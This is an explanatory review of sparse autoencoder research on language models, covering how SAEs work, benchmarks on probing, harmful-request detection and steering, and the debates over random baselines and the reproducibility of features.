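Neural networks are hard to understand partly because many of their neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few features are present in any one text.

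An SAE is a separate, simpler network that tries to recover the features. It has a dictionary of items called latents, usually many more than there are neurons. Its first half, the encoder, takes a list of activations x and computes a value for each latent:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ a constant for latent i, and b is a list of constants subtracted from every set of activations. Negative results become zero, so most latents can be off at any time. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the latents that are on:

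x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each latent has a direction dᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as x. During training, the SAE's weights, constants and directions change so as to lower the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second part is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ.

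Suppose there are two activations, x = (3, 4), and three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b = 0 and λ = 0.1.

| Latents that are on | Rebuilt activations | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| First at 3, second at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Third at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

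Two combinations rebuild the activations perfectly, but the one with a single latent has a lower penalty. The last row has the lowest loss, although its reconstruction is slightly wrong. An SAE trained this way loses some accuracy in exchange for sparsity, so its latents contain a little less information than the activations.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. Researchers look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly to find out what it stands for. The SAEs in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection work similarly, but their penalty depends on the number of active latents rather than the sum of the latents' values.

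### What researchers hoped to gain

Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good set of features would let researchers monitor a network for a particular feature, change the network's behaviour predictably by adjusting features, and show that it was relying on a given property of a text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had reported a few weeks earlier, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, that SAEs could locate the features a model uses for a task more precisely than other methods.

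In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had sketched a more ambitious plan to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Olah (2023) explained the appeal in *Interpretability Dreams*. Safety researchers would like to establish that a model will not lie in any situation, but ordinary tests measure average performance on a sample of cases. A complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", though Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

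Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their dictionary had 34 million latents, and they speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find.

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind, later the first author of his team's negative report, doubted in 2024 that longer lists of features would lead to understanding. His personal essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model that stores colour and shape separately, with three possible values for each. Six latents would describe it, but a large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination such as "red triangle", and so hide the fact that the model stores colour and shape separately. Smith thought that checking every feature for safety might not be a good strategy unless a model's whole computation consists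 of features that people can understand one at a time. He added that SAEs could be useful even if that assumption was false.

Nobody has an independent list of a model's true features to compare a sparse autoencoder's dictionary with, so researchers looked for practical tasks on which a good dictionary should help.

### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They trained the ordinary probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they passed the same activations through a Gemma Scope SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values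 differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a linear probe to those latents alone.

They did not expect this to help when good data were plentiful, because an SAE loses some information. But an ordinary probe has thousands of weights, and when data are poor it may fit accidental patterns. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should fit such patterns less often, so they tested four conditions in which a good probe is hard to learn.

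| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | Between 5% and 95% of examples are "yes" | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts altered, for example by translation | Often worse |

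For the first two conditions, the researchers imitated someone who must choose among several available methods. They tested five ordinary methods on validation examples, selected the best, and scored it on separate test examples. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. SAE probes were selected on up to 40 datasets, but adding them did not raise the average test score. The other two conditions make validation examples unreliable, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with one ordinary probe.

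This procedure guards against an error that had misled the team. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers picked the best method by looking at the test scores. Nobody can do that in practice, and the gain disappeared when they used validation scores.

An SAE probe can fail when the test data differs from the training data. In one example, the task was to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room", and one latent seemed well suited to it because its automatic description read "mentions of living rooms". The latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after translation into French, where 0.5 is the score for guessing. It does not respond to the French phrase at all, so the SAE had found something narrower than the concept in the description.

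Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, so it gives little support to proponents who promise that a better variant will solve the problem.

In the discussion under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, one reader argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe. The researchers had used the same layer of the model for every dataset, the one where ordinary probes did best on average. If a model does not represent a concept in a few features at that layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many more weak signals than a probe limited to 16 latents. Another participant agreed that this was a fair point but doubted that it made a big difference. The paper acknowledges that a model's true features might give a probe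 only a mild advantage.

### Anthropic's small advantage on biology

An earlier article from Anthropic, *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* (October 2024), reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting the misuse of biology. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic data and tested them on several other datasets. According to the full version in the Transformer Circuits Thread, some of the SAEs had been trained with extra biology text so that they would learn better biology features. Anthropic asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

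Part of the advantage came from pooling, which takes the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in a text. A clue in the first sentence then counts as much as one in the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried pooling on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% without pooling.

Anthropic had pooled its baseline too, by taking the highest value of each activation. Kantamneni and colleagues considered this a weak baseline because a single activation rarely means anything by itself, so they built a stronger one, a probe that learns which tokens to give most weight. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's data, so they could not rule out that detecting biology misuse is one of the few tasks on which SAEs do win.

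### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their test on recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, a task with an obvious safety use. The label depended only on the user's intent, so a harmful request counted as harmful even when a trick in its wording stopped the model from refusing it.

Two additions made the task harder. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training, and some harmful-looking text appeared inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The probes were trained on 4,046 examples. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

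An ordinary linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. The second score means that the probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it did.

The best single latent could not properly separate even the training examples. Probes with about twenty latents separated them and also did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution test.

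Smith and colleagues then tested whether training data explained the SAEs' poor performance. The Gemma Scope SAEs had learned from general text, so they may have lacked features that matter mainly in conversations with a chatbot. The team trained new SAEs on chat data and also trained the old ones further on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but they closed only about half of the gap to the ordinary probe. Because the team tested this explanation before publishing, readers can see how much of the failure it accounts for.

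In another experiment, they fitted an ordinary probe to the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, so it could use everything the SAE preserved, with no limit on the number of latents. Its AUROC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations by only 0.002 on new in-distribution examples, but by 0.048 out of distribution, or 0.039 after the further training. So these SAEs discarded some information about harmful intent, and this reduced the probe's performance more on unfamiliar data.

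The comparison favoured the ordinary probe in one respect. While inspecting the SAE's latents, the DeepMind team had noticed that the harmless training examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such accidental differences before the main test. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect question marks and generalised less well. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in their own data with ordinary probes, so the DeepMind team thought it could probably have found these differences without an SAE.

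Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening but said that these alone would not have made them change direction. They also considered the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, and other teams' failed attempts to use SAEs to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge from them. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods.

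### Was the contest unfair?

One reader of the DeepMind report objected that a linear probe is "in some sense the optimal tool for the job". A researcher with clean examples of a concept can fit a probe directly to it, whereas an SAE is trained without the labels and preserves only part of the information in the activations. The reader also suggested that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which matches the benchmark's definition of harmful intent in nearly every case, but not all. An SAE that found the model's concept would have worked as intended but still scored lower than the probe on the benchmark.

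Smith and colleagues had granted part of this in their report. They wrote that nobody should be surprised if a probe trained with labels wins on data like its training data. But the probe that does best there may not do best on unfamiliar data, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. They described the result as the opposite of what they had predicted for good SAEs. Readers know of this prediction only from a report written after the result, but researchers have little reason to invent a prediction that makes their own method look worse. Kantamneni and colleagues had started with much the same expectation.

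The team's later doubts about its prediction give the objection some support. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. In hindsight, they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat an ordinary probe out of distribution. Harmful intent may combine very many concepts, or may depend on what the data's labellers happen to consider harmful. An SAE may also have latents for misleading patterns that are as clear as those for the real signal, in which case limiting the number of latents does not help the probe find the right ones. But these SAEs may just have been bad at learning the relevant concepts. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly true.

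The test was therefore weaker evidence about the quality of SAEs than the team had expected when designing it. But accepting the objection in full means giving up one of the original hopes for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues had listed monitoring a network for a specific feature as a use of a good decomposition, and a developer who wants to monitor for harmful requests can usually collect examples of them. If a probe trained on labelled examples is always better in such cases, SAEs would be useful in monitoring only for dangers that nobody has thought to label.

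The reader proposed testing SAEs instead on how well they predict the model's own behaviour, for instance whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. An SAE that has found the model's real concepts should do well at this. The reply is more than a complaint because SAEs could fail the new test, but the test would not end the argument. Researchers could train a linear probe on examples of refusals, and if the probe won, a defender could again say that probes are the optimal tool for a labelled concept.

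### Did the test measure sparse autoencoders at all?

The DeepMind report also led to an exchange on the social network X, which Marks copied into the discussion under the report. The interpretability researcher Tom McGrath said he cared more about the goal than the details of the method, and was excited about unsupervised learning because he considered it the only way to learn something new about a model. Neel Nanda, a coauthor of both negative studies, replied that the early hopes for SAEs had gone further. Researchers had wanted to discover unknown features, represent them crisply, and break a model down completely. Nanda thought discovery remained promising, and said his team had tested the other two hopes.

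Marks argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a probe on a few of its latents might still not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He had never seen a strong reason to believe this, and if it is false, the negative result is stronger evidence against interpretability in general than against SAEs.

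This reply attributes the failure to an auxiliary assumption, and it is a reasonable answer to the results for probes with few latents. It does not explain the result with reconstructed activations. That experiment did not limit the number of latents, and a complete SAE would have lost nothing. Marks accepted that poor reconstruction counts against SAEs specifically.

Nanda answered that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with "close but worse performance", but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the report, agreed with Marks that the lesson was broader. He had lowered his expectations of interpretability as a whole and mostly moved on to other work.

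### Vague understanding and the SHIFT method

Marks also said that he had never needed SAEs to be complete or exact. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. Such a reply can look as if he lowered the standard after the failure, so Marks cited earlier statements. In April 2024, almost a year before the DeepMind report, he had described a core thesis of his research as "maybe shitty understanding of model cognition is already enough" for safety applications. He also quoted private messages he had sent to Nanda around then. Outsiders cannot check those messages, but Nanda took part in the discussion and could have disputed them.

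The record supports Marks's account of his own aims but does not show that the field shared them. Marks acknowledged that many people, perhaps most, had valued SAEs as a step towards listing and checking every feature, and that they probably had to change their minds a good deal.

His main example of a use for approximate understanding is SHIFT, a method from a 2024 paper he coauthored, *Sparse Feature Circuits*. SHIFT is meant to correct a known bias in a classifier. Suppose a researcher wants to predict people's professions from short biographies, but all the nurses in her data are women and all the professors are men. A classifier trained on these data may learn to detect gender instead. She can't fix this by adding examples if she has no biographies of male nurses or female professors, and she may have no data labelled for gender alone. With SHIFT, she looks at the latents the classifier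 relies on, judges which ones concern gender, and switches those off, which requires only a rough idea of what each latent means.

Marks considered this a fairer test of SAEs than the DeepMind experiment because a person who understands the latents decides which ones the classifier may use, whereas an automatic procedure chose them in the DeepMind experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to this test when they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. This improved some SAE probes on shifted data, but the gains were much smaller than the losses the shift had caused.

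Other researchers found that a baseline for SHIFT, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also works well. Marks conceded that the task had been easier than he thought, and that he was now less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated biases. He maintained that the general argument still holds, because almost no other technique can remove a bias without data that isolate it. Deleting words doesn't need such data either, but it works only when particular words reveal the bias.

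Marks gave the example of a model that might give either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks its user believes. The two mostly coincide in ordinary training data, and no list of words separates them. Contrast-consistent search failed on a similar problem when it found Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of a film review. Another participant doubted that developers would often face such a problem, since they could put the effort that interpretability requires into collecting better data instead. Marks's case for SAEs depends on problems where developers cannot get better data, and neither SHIFT's success on the biographies nor the DeepMind team's failure with harmful requests tested SAEs on such a problem.

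## Steering with sparse autoencoders: were the wrong features chosen?

Researchers also hoped to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it writes. The usual way is to pick the latent for a concept and add a multiple of its direction to the activations:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is the latent's direction and α is the steering strength. In 2024 Anthropic amplified latents for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in all its answers. Christopher Potts of Stanford University points out in *Methodological disaster zone*, his annotated lyrics to a rap song about interpretability, that Anthropic had not compared this steering with simply prompting the model.

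### AxBench

Potts, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published such a comparison in January 2025. Their benchmark, AxBench, uses Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and 500 concepts. Each concept is paired with a Gemma Scope latent whose published label names it.

In the detection task, a method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. In the steering task, it has to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. There are ten instructions per concept, five for choosing the strength of the steering and five for the test. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), whether it addresses the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the formula that combines the three ratings of an answer:

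score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a model that just repeats the name of the concept scores 0.

The table combines scores from Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* with AxBench's fine-tuning results, as quoted in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). Detection scores are AUROCs averaged over both models, where guessing scores 0.5. Steering scores are for two layers of the larger model.

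| Method | Detection | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | – | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
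| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Difference in means is a simple method that averages the activations of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the steering direction. It beat SAEs on both tasks. On detection, even a classifier based only on which words a text contains scored 0.914, far above the SAE latents chosen by their labels and almost level with those chosen using labelled texts. The AxBench team invented ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples, so the critics had a stake in the comparison, but they also reported that prompting steers much better than ReFT-r1.

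The last two rows may show what went wrong. Choosing the latent with labelled texts raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but left steering unchanged. The linear probe was among the best detectors but the worst at steering. By the critics' own figures, then, a direction that detects a concept well may be useless for producing it.

### A latent that fires on "primary" and writes "school"

Arad and colleagues replied that SAEs had steered badly partly because nobody had a principled way of choosing the latents. Labels based on the texts that activate a latent show what it responds to but not what it makes the model write.

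One of their examples is a latent in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary". They amplified it while the model continued the sentence "She saw a". At low strength the model wrote about a woman in the distance, as it might have done anyway, and at medium strength it wrote about a teacher. At high strength it wrote "school" over and over, with an occasional "education" or "primary". The latent apparently records that the current word is "primary", so amplifying it makes the model predict what usually comes after that word.

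By contrast, a latent in layer 22 has a direction that points towards the word "hair", and when the model was steered with it at a suitable strength, it wrote about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues call the "primary" latent an input feature and the "hair" latent an output feature.

They find output features with a score that takes four steps to compute.

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words. Keep the twenty tokens that come out highest.
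2. Give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and record the probability and rank of each of these tokens as the next token.
3. Amplify the latent strongly and record them again.
4. Take the best-ranked of the twenty, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and compute (1 − r/V) · p. The output score is this value with the latent amplified minus the value without.

For a token near the top of the ranking, r/V is almost zero, so the score is roughly the probability that the model's next word is one the latent points to. The "hair" latent scores 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005. A separate input score measures the share of the tokens that most activate a latent that are among its twenty tokens. On the input score, the "primary" latent gets 0.82 and the "hair" latent 0.

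Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 latents from every layer of the two Gemma models. Input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Few latents scored high on both, and those few tended to steer oddly. One that points to "contact", for example, made the model write "lenses".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, later found much the same gap with a different method. They built an AI agent that describes what activates a latent and, separately, what the latent promotes. Among 215 latents of the smaller Gemma model for which both descriptions passed their tests, the two differed in meaning in 70.7% of cases. One latent activates on tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst"; the researchers found no reason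 for this. The percentage is approximate because two human reviewers agreed on how input and output were related for only 70% of a sample of 40 latents.

### How much did filtering recover?

Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering task on the 9-billion-parameter model, dropping the latents with low output scores. They reported a two- to threefold improvement.

| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
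|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Much of the improvement was already present in Arad and colleagues' unfiltered rerun. Filtering multiplied the rerun's score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggested that the rest of the improvement might come from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. They had also used another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

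Their way of averaging may matter as well. They describe averaging each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer. Suppose one of two fluent answers includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and the other follows the instruction but omits the concept. AxBench gives both answers 0. Averaging first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of these is 1.2. Averaging first never lowers a score, and it raises scores most when steering is erratic.

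The filter closed about 82% of the gap to AxBench's LoRA score at layer 20 and 43% at layer 31. It closed about 32% of the gap to prompting at layer 20 and 12% at layer 31. These percentages are rough because Arad and colleagues took the LoRA and prompting scores from AxBench and did not rerun those methods with their own judge.

When the filter drops a latent, it also drops the concept paired with it, so the filtered SAEs were tested only on concepts that had a good latent, while the other methods' averages cover all the concepts. LoRA or difference in means might also do better on the concepts that are left. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents in the sample from all layers, and someone who wants to steer towards one of the missing concepts has to find another latent or use another method.

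### Did the repair predict its gain?

The distinction behind the filter predates AxBench, so proponents of SAEs did not invent it to explain the negative result away. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025), which appeared in the same month as AxBench, already recommended describing latents by their effect on the output. Two months earlier, *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) had gone further. Instead of using a latent's own direction, its method estimates how any added vector changes the latents and builds one that raises the target latent with few side effects.

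Arad and colleagues also made a falsifiable prediction that latents with high output scores would steer better. Their first test was somewhat circular because it counted how often the steered text contained the latent's twenty tokens, which is nearly what the output score measures. AxBench was a better test because its judge rates the concept rather than a list of tokens, and the filter helped there too.

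Liu and colleagues found no such gain when they applied the output-score filter to layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B under AxBench's own rules. Their figures imply that it did about 6% worse than no filter, averaged over different numbers of latents kept. A filter based on their agent's descriptions did 23% better than no filter, but the score without a filter was only 0.140, while prompting scores 0.731 on the same model and layer. They did not take the output-score result as a refutation of Arad and colleagues, because the model, the judge, the instructions and the rule for choosing the steering strength all differed.

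A third team, Wang and colleagues, selected latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). This raised average steering scores on several models, including from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B. The case that AxBench used poor latents is therefore fairly strong, though no single rule for finding better ones has yet worked everywhere.

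### Better labels, and who else could have used them

Unlike several later repairs, the output score needs no examples of the concept, so it preserves the main attraction of SAEs over supervised methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They matched each tag to the latents that fire on a large share of the words in posts with that tag, then kept the 50 best matches that also passed a low output-score threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, the latents from several of the forums steered about as well as AxBench reported for LoRA. The result also held at a layer they had not used to tune the procedure.

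Arad and colleagues had concluded that what activates a latent is a poor guide to how well it steers. Part of Jørgensen and Hansen's result seems to conflict with this. They chose latents mainly by what activates them, and removing the output score made only a modest difference. The two findings may be compatible, since a latent that stays active throughout a post about baseball probably tracks the topic, while one that activates on a single word, like the "primary" latent, may only help the model predict the next word.

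Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the SAEs' sparsity made little difference. Defenders might otherwise have blamed AxBench's results on its SAEs, which were less sparse than others in the collection. AxBench used them because they had published labels.

But anyone with thousands of tagged posts could also use them to compute a difference in means or to fine-tune the model. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their latents with AxBench's old scores for those methods, which were measured on other concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because "baseball" is easier to understand than many of the original descriptions, so fine-tuning with LoRA might have improved too. Potts made the same general complaint about work on SAEs, writing that researchers advertise the method as unsupervised but "supervised signals creep in".

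Gerlach, in *SAELogits*, gives SAEs a more limited role. The method looks for latents whose activation is characteristic of a concept, checks that they make sense, and adds their directions together. It needs no training. On AxBench's 500 concepts at layer 31 it scored 0.351, more than double the 0.158 for difference in means but below the 0.401 for ReFT-r1. Another hybrid, in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025), starts from a difference in means, subtracts latents that look like noise and adds related ones that the examples missed. Using labels is no objection here, because difference in means uses them too and the SAE only has to improve on it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores does not work best, and suggests adding similar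 latents that cover other parts of the same concept.

### Is prompting a fair opponent?

Prompting still performs much better. It scores about 1.07 on the larger model, roughly twice the best filtered SAE result. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that their latents do not match prompting, although they claim in their paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

They suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. This defence would be stronger if no method that works on a model's internals could match prompting. But HyperSteer, a network trained to produce steering vectors, scores 1.091 at layer 20 on Stanford NLP's leaderboard, against 1.075 for prompting. It is also slightly ahead on the smaller model.

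A stronger objection to AxBench is that prompting can easily do its task, which is to get a harmless topic into an answer. Safety researchers would want steering mostly for models that disregard their prompts. The reruns kept AxBench's task, so they don't show whether well-chosen latents would help with those models.

Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend steering with latents in commercial products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model but consider it useful in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label describes a real effect and not a coincidence in the texts used to find it.

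## Random baselines and the dispute over how sparse autoencoders are scored

Researchers test how useful a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is for probing and steering. They also score its dictionary of features directly, and SAEs had generally done well by this measure. From 2025, critics showed that partly random dictionaries, and dictionaries trained on networks that had learned nothing, could score almost as well. Defenders could answer that the scores were flawed, but researchers had used the same scores as evidence that SAEs worked.

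### How researchers score a dictionary

The first score, explained variance, measures how well the latents rebuild a model's activations:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

As before, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations x, and x̄ is the average of all the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The second score, sparsity, is the average number of latents active at once. Since SAEs trade accuracy for sparsity, researchers compare designs at the same sparsity.

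Neither score measures whether a person could understand the latents. A dictionary may contain 100,000 latents, so researchers use a language model to measure what they call automated interpretability.

1. They collect texts on which a latent fires strongly.
2. A language model reads these texts and writes a short description of the latent.
3. A language model receives the description and a new set of texts, and predicts which of them make the latent fire.
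4. The latent's score depends on how often the predictions are right.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents this way would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. A high score means only that the description predicts when the latent fires.

### A useless dictionary with a high score

Averaging these scores over all latents can be misleading, as Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed with a hypothetical dictionary. Most of its latents each detect one particular pair of tokens, which is easy to describe. The few remaining latents do all the reconstruction of the activations, and no one can interpret them. The following numbers are invented.

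| Latents | Number | How often each fires | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs | 98,000 | 0.001% of tokens | 0.9 |
| The rest | 2,000 | 50% of tokens | 0.1 |

The plain average is 0.88. Weighting each latent by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.10, which is closer to what a researcher would find by looking up the latents active in an ordinary sentence. The sparsity score would also reveal the problem with this dictionary, since about 1,000 latents are active at once. But real SAEs have a milder form of the problem, because some of their latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these latents often seem meaningless.

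Smith and colleagues recommended reporting the weighted average alongside the plain one. When they compared several SAE designs, the plain averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that nearly all the designs became less interpretable as more latents were active at once. They also noted that their own earlier work had sampled latents uniformly.

They tried a training penalty on latents that fire often, which mostly raised the weighted score. But they warned that the penalty might just split one meaningless latent into several rarer ones. Frequent latents may also be meaningful in ways nobody understands yet.

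### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One random version had the weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. As a control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

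They scored 100 latents from each SAE. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had made a similar comparison on a one-layer model in 2023 and found a clear difference.

In the random networks, most latents responded to only one token or a few. One fired on "Stark" in the name of an orchestra from Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. In the trained model, some latents in later layers responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. The average score hides this difference because a latent for a single token is easy to describe.

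Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. They later changed the title to fault the metrics, and they write that they do not claim SAEs capture nothing more from trained models than from random ones. So the critics narrowed their claim too, though their experiments had never supported the broader one.

A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarised replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers as saying that the results were valid but partly explained by the method of automated interpretability. The measurements of Heap and colleagues support that reply, since simply counting the tokens a latent responds to did separate trained from random networks.

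Another possible explanation is that random networks preserve structure from the text. In Heap and colleagues' illustration, the inputs are sums of a few features, x = Dz, where z lists which features are present and D gives their directions. A random layer W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are present in new directions, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found, in small experiments, that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, but they left open which effect matters more.

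This explanation defends SAEs against the charge of inventing patterns. But if an SAE finds features of the text that would be present in any network's activations, its latents are weak evidence of what a model has learned or what it computes, which is what safety researchers want to know. Heap and colleagues cite a study that offers some reassurance, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. They caution that chess differs from language, where useful concepts such as "serendipitous" are rare and therefore easy for an SAE to pick out.

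### Different runs find different latents

If SAEs find the features a model really uses, two training runs should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

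The share of latents that matched across runs was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs increased the matches only slowly, and even with nine on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. The unmatched latents scored lower on interpretability on average, but many had good descriptions, so a single run misses features that people could understand.

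The result depends partly on the SAE's design. An older type agreed more from run to run than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of latents on, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs of the older type had found over 90% agreement. Longer training also increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries reduced it, which counts against the hope that they will converge on one true list of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continues the argument, claiming in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

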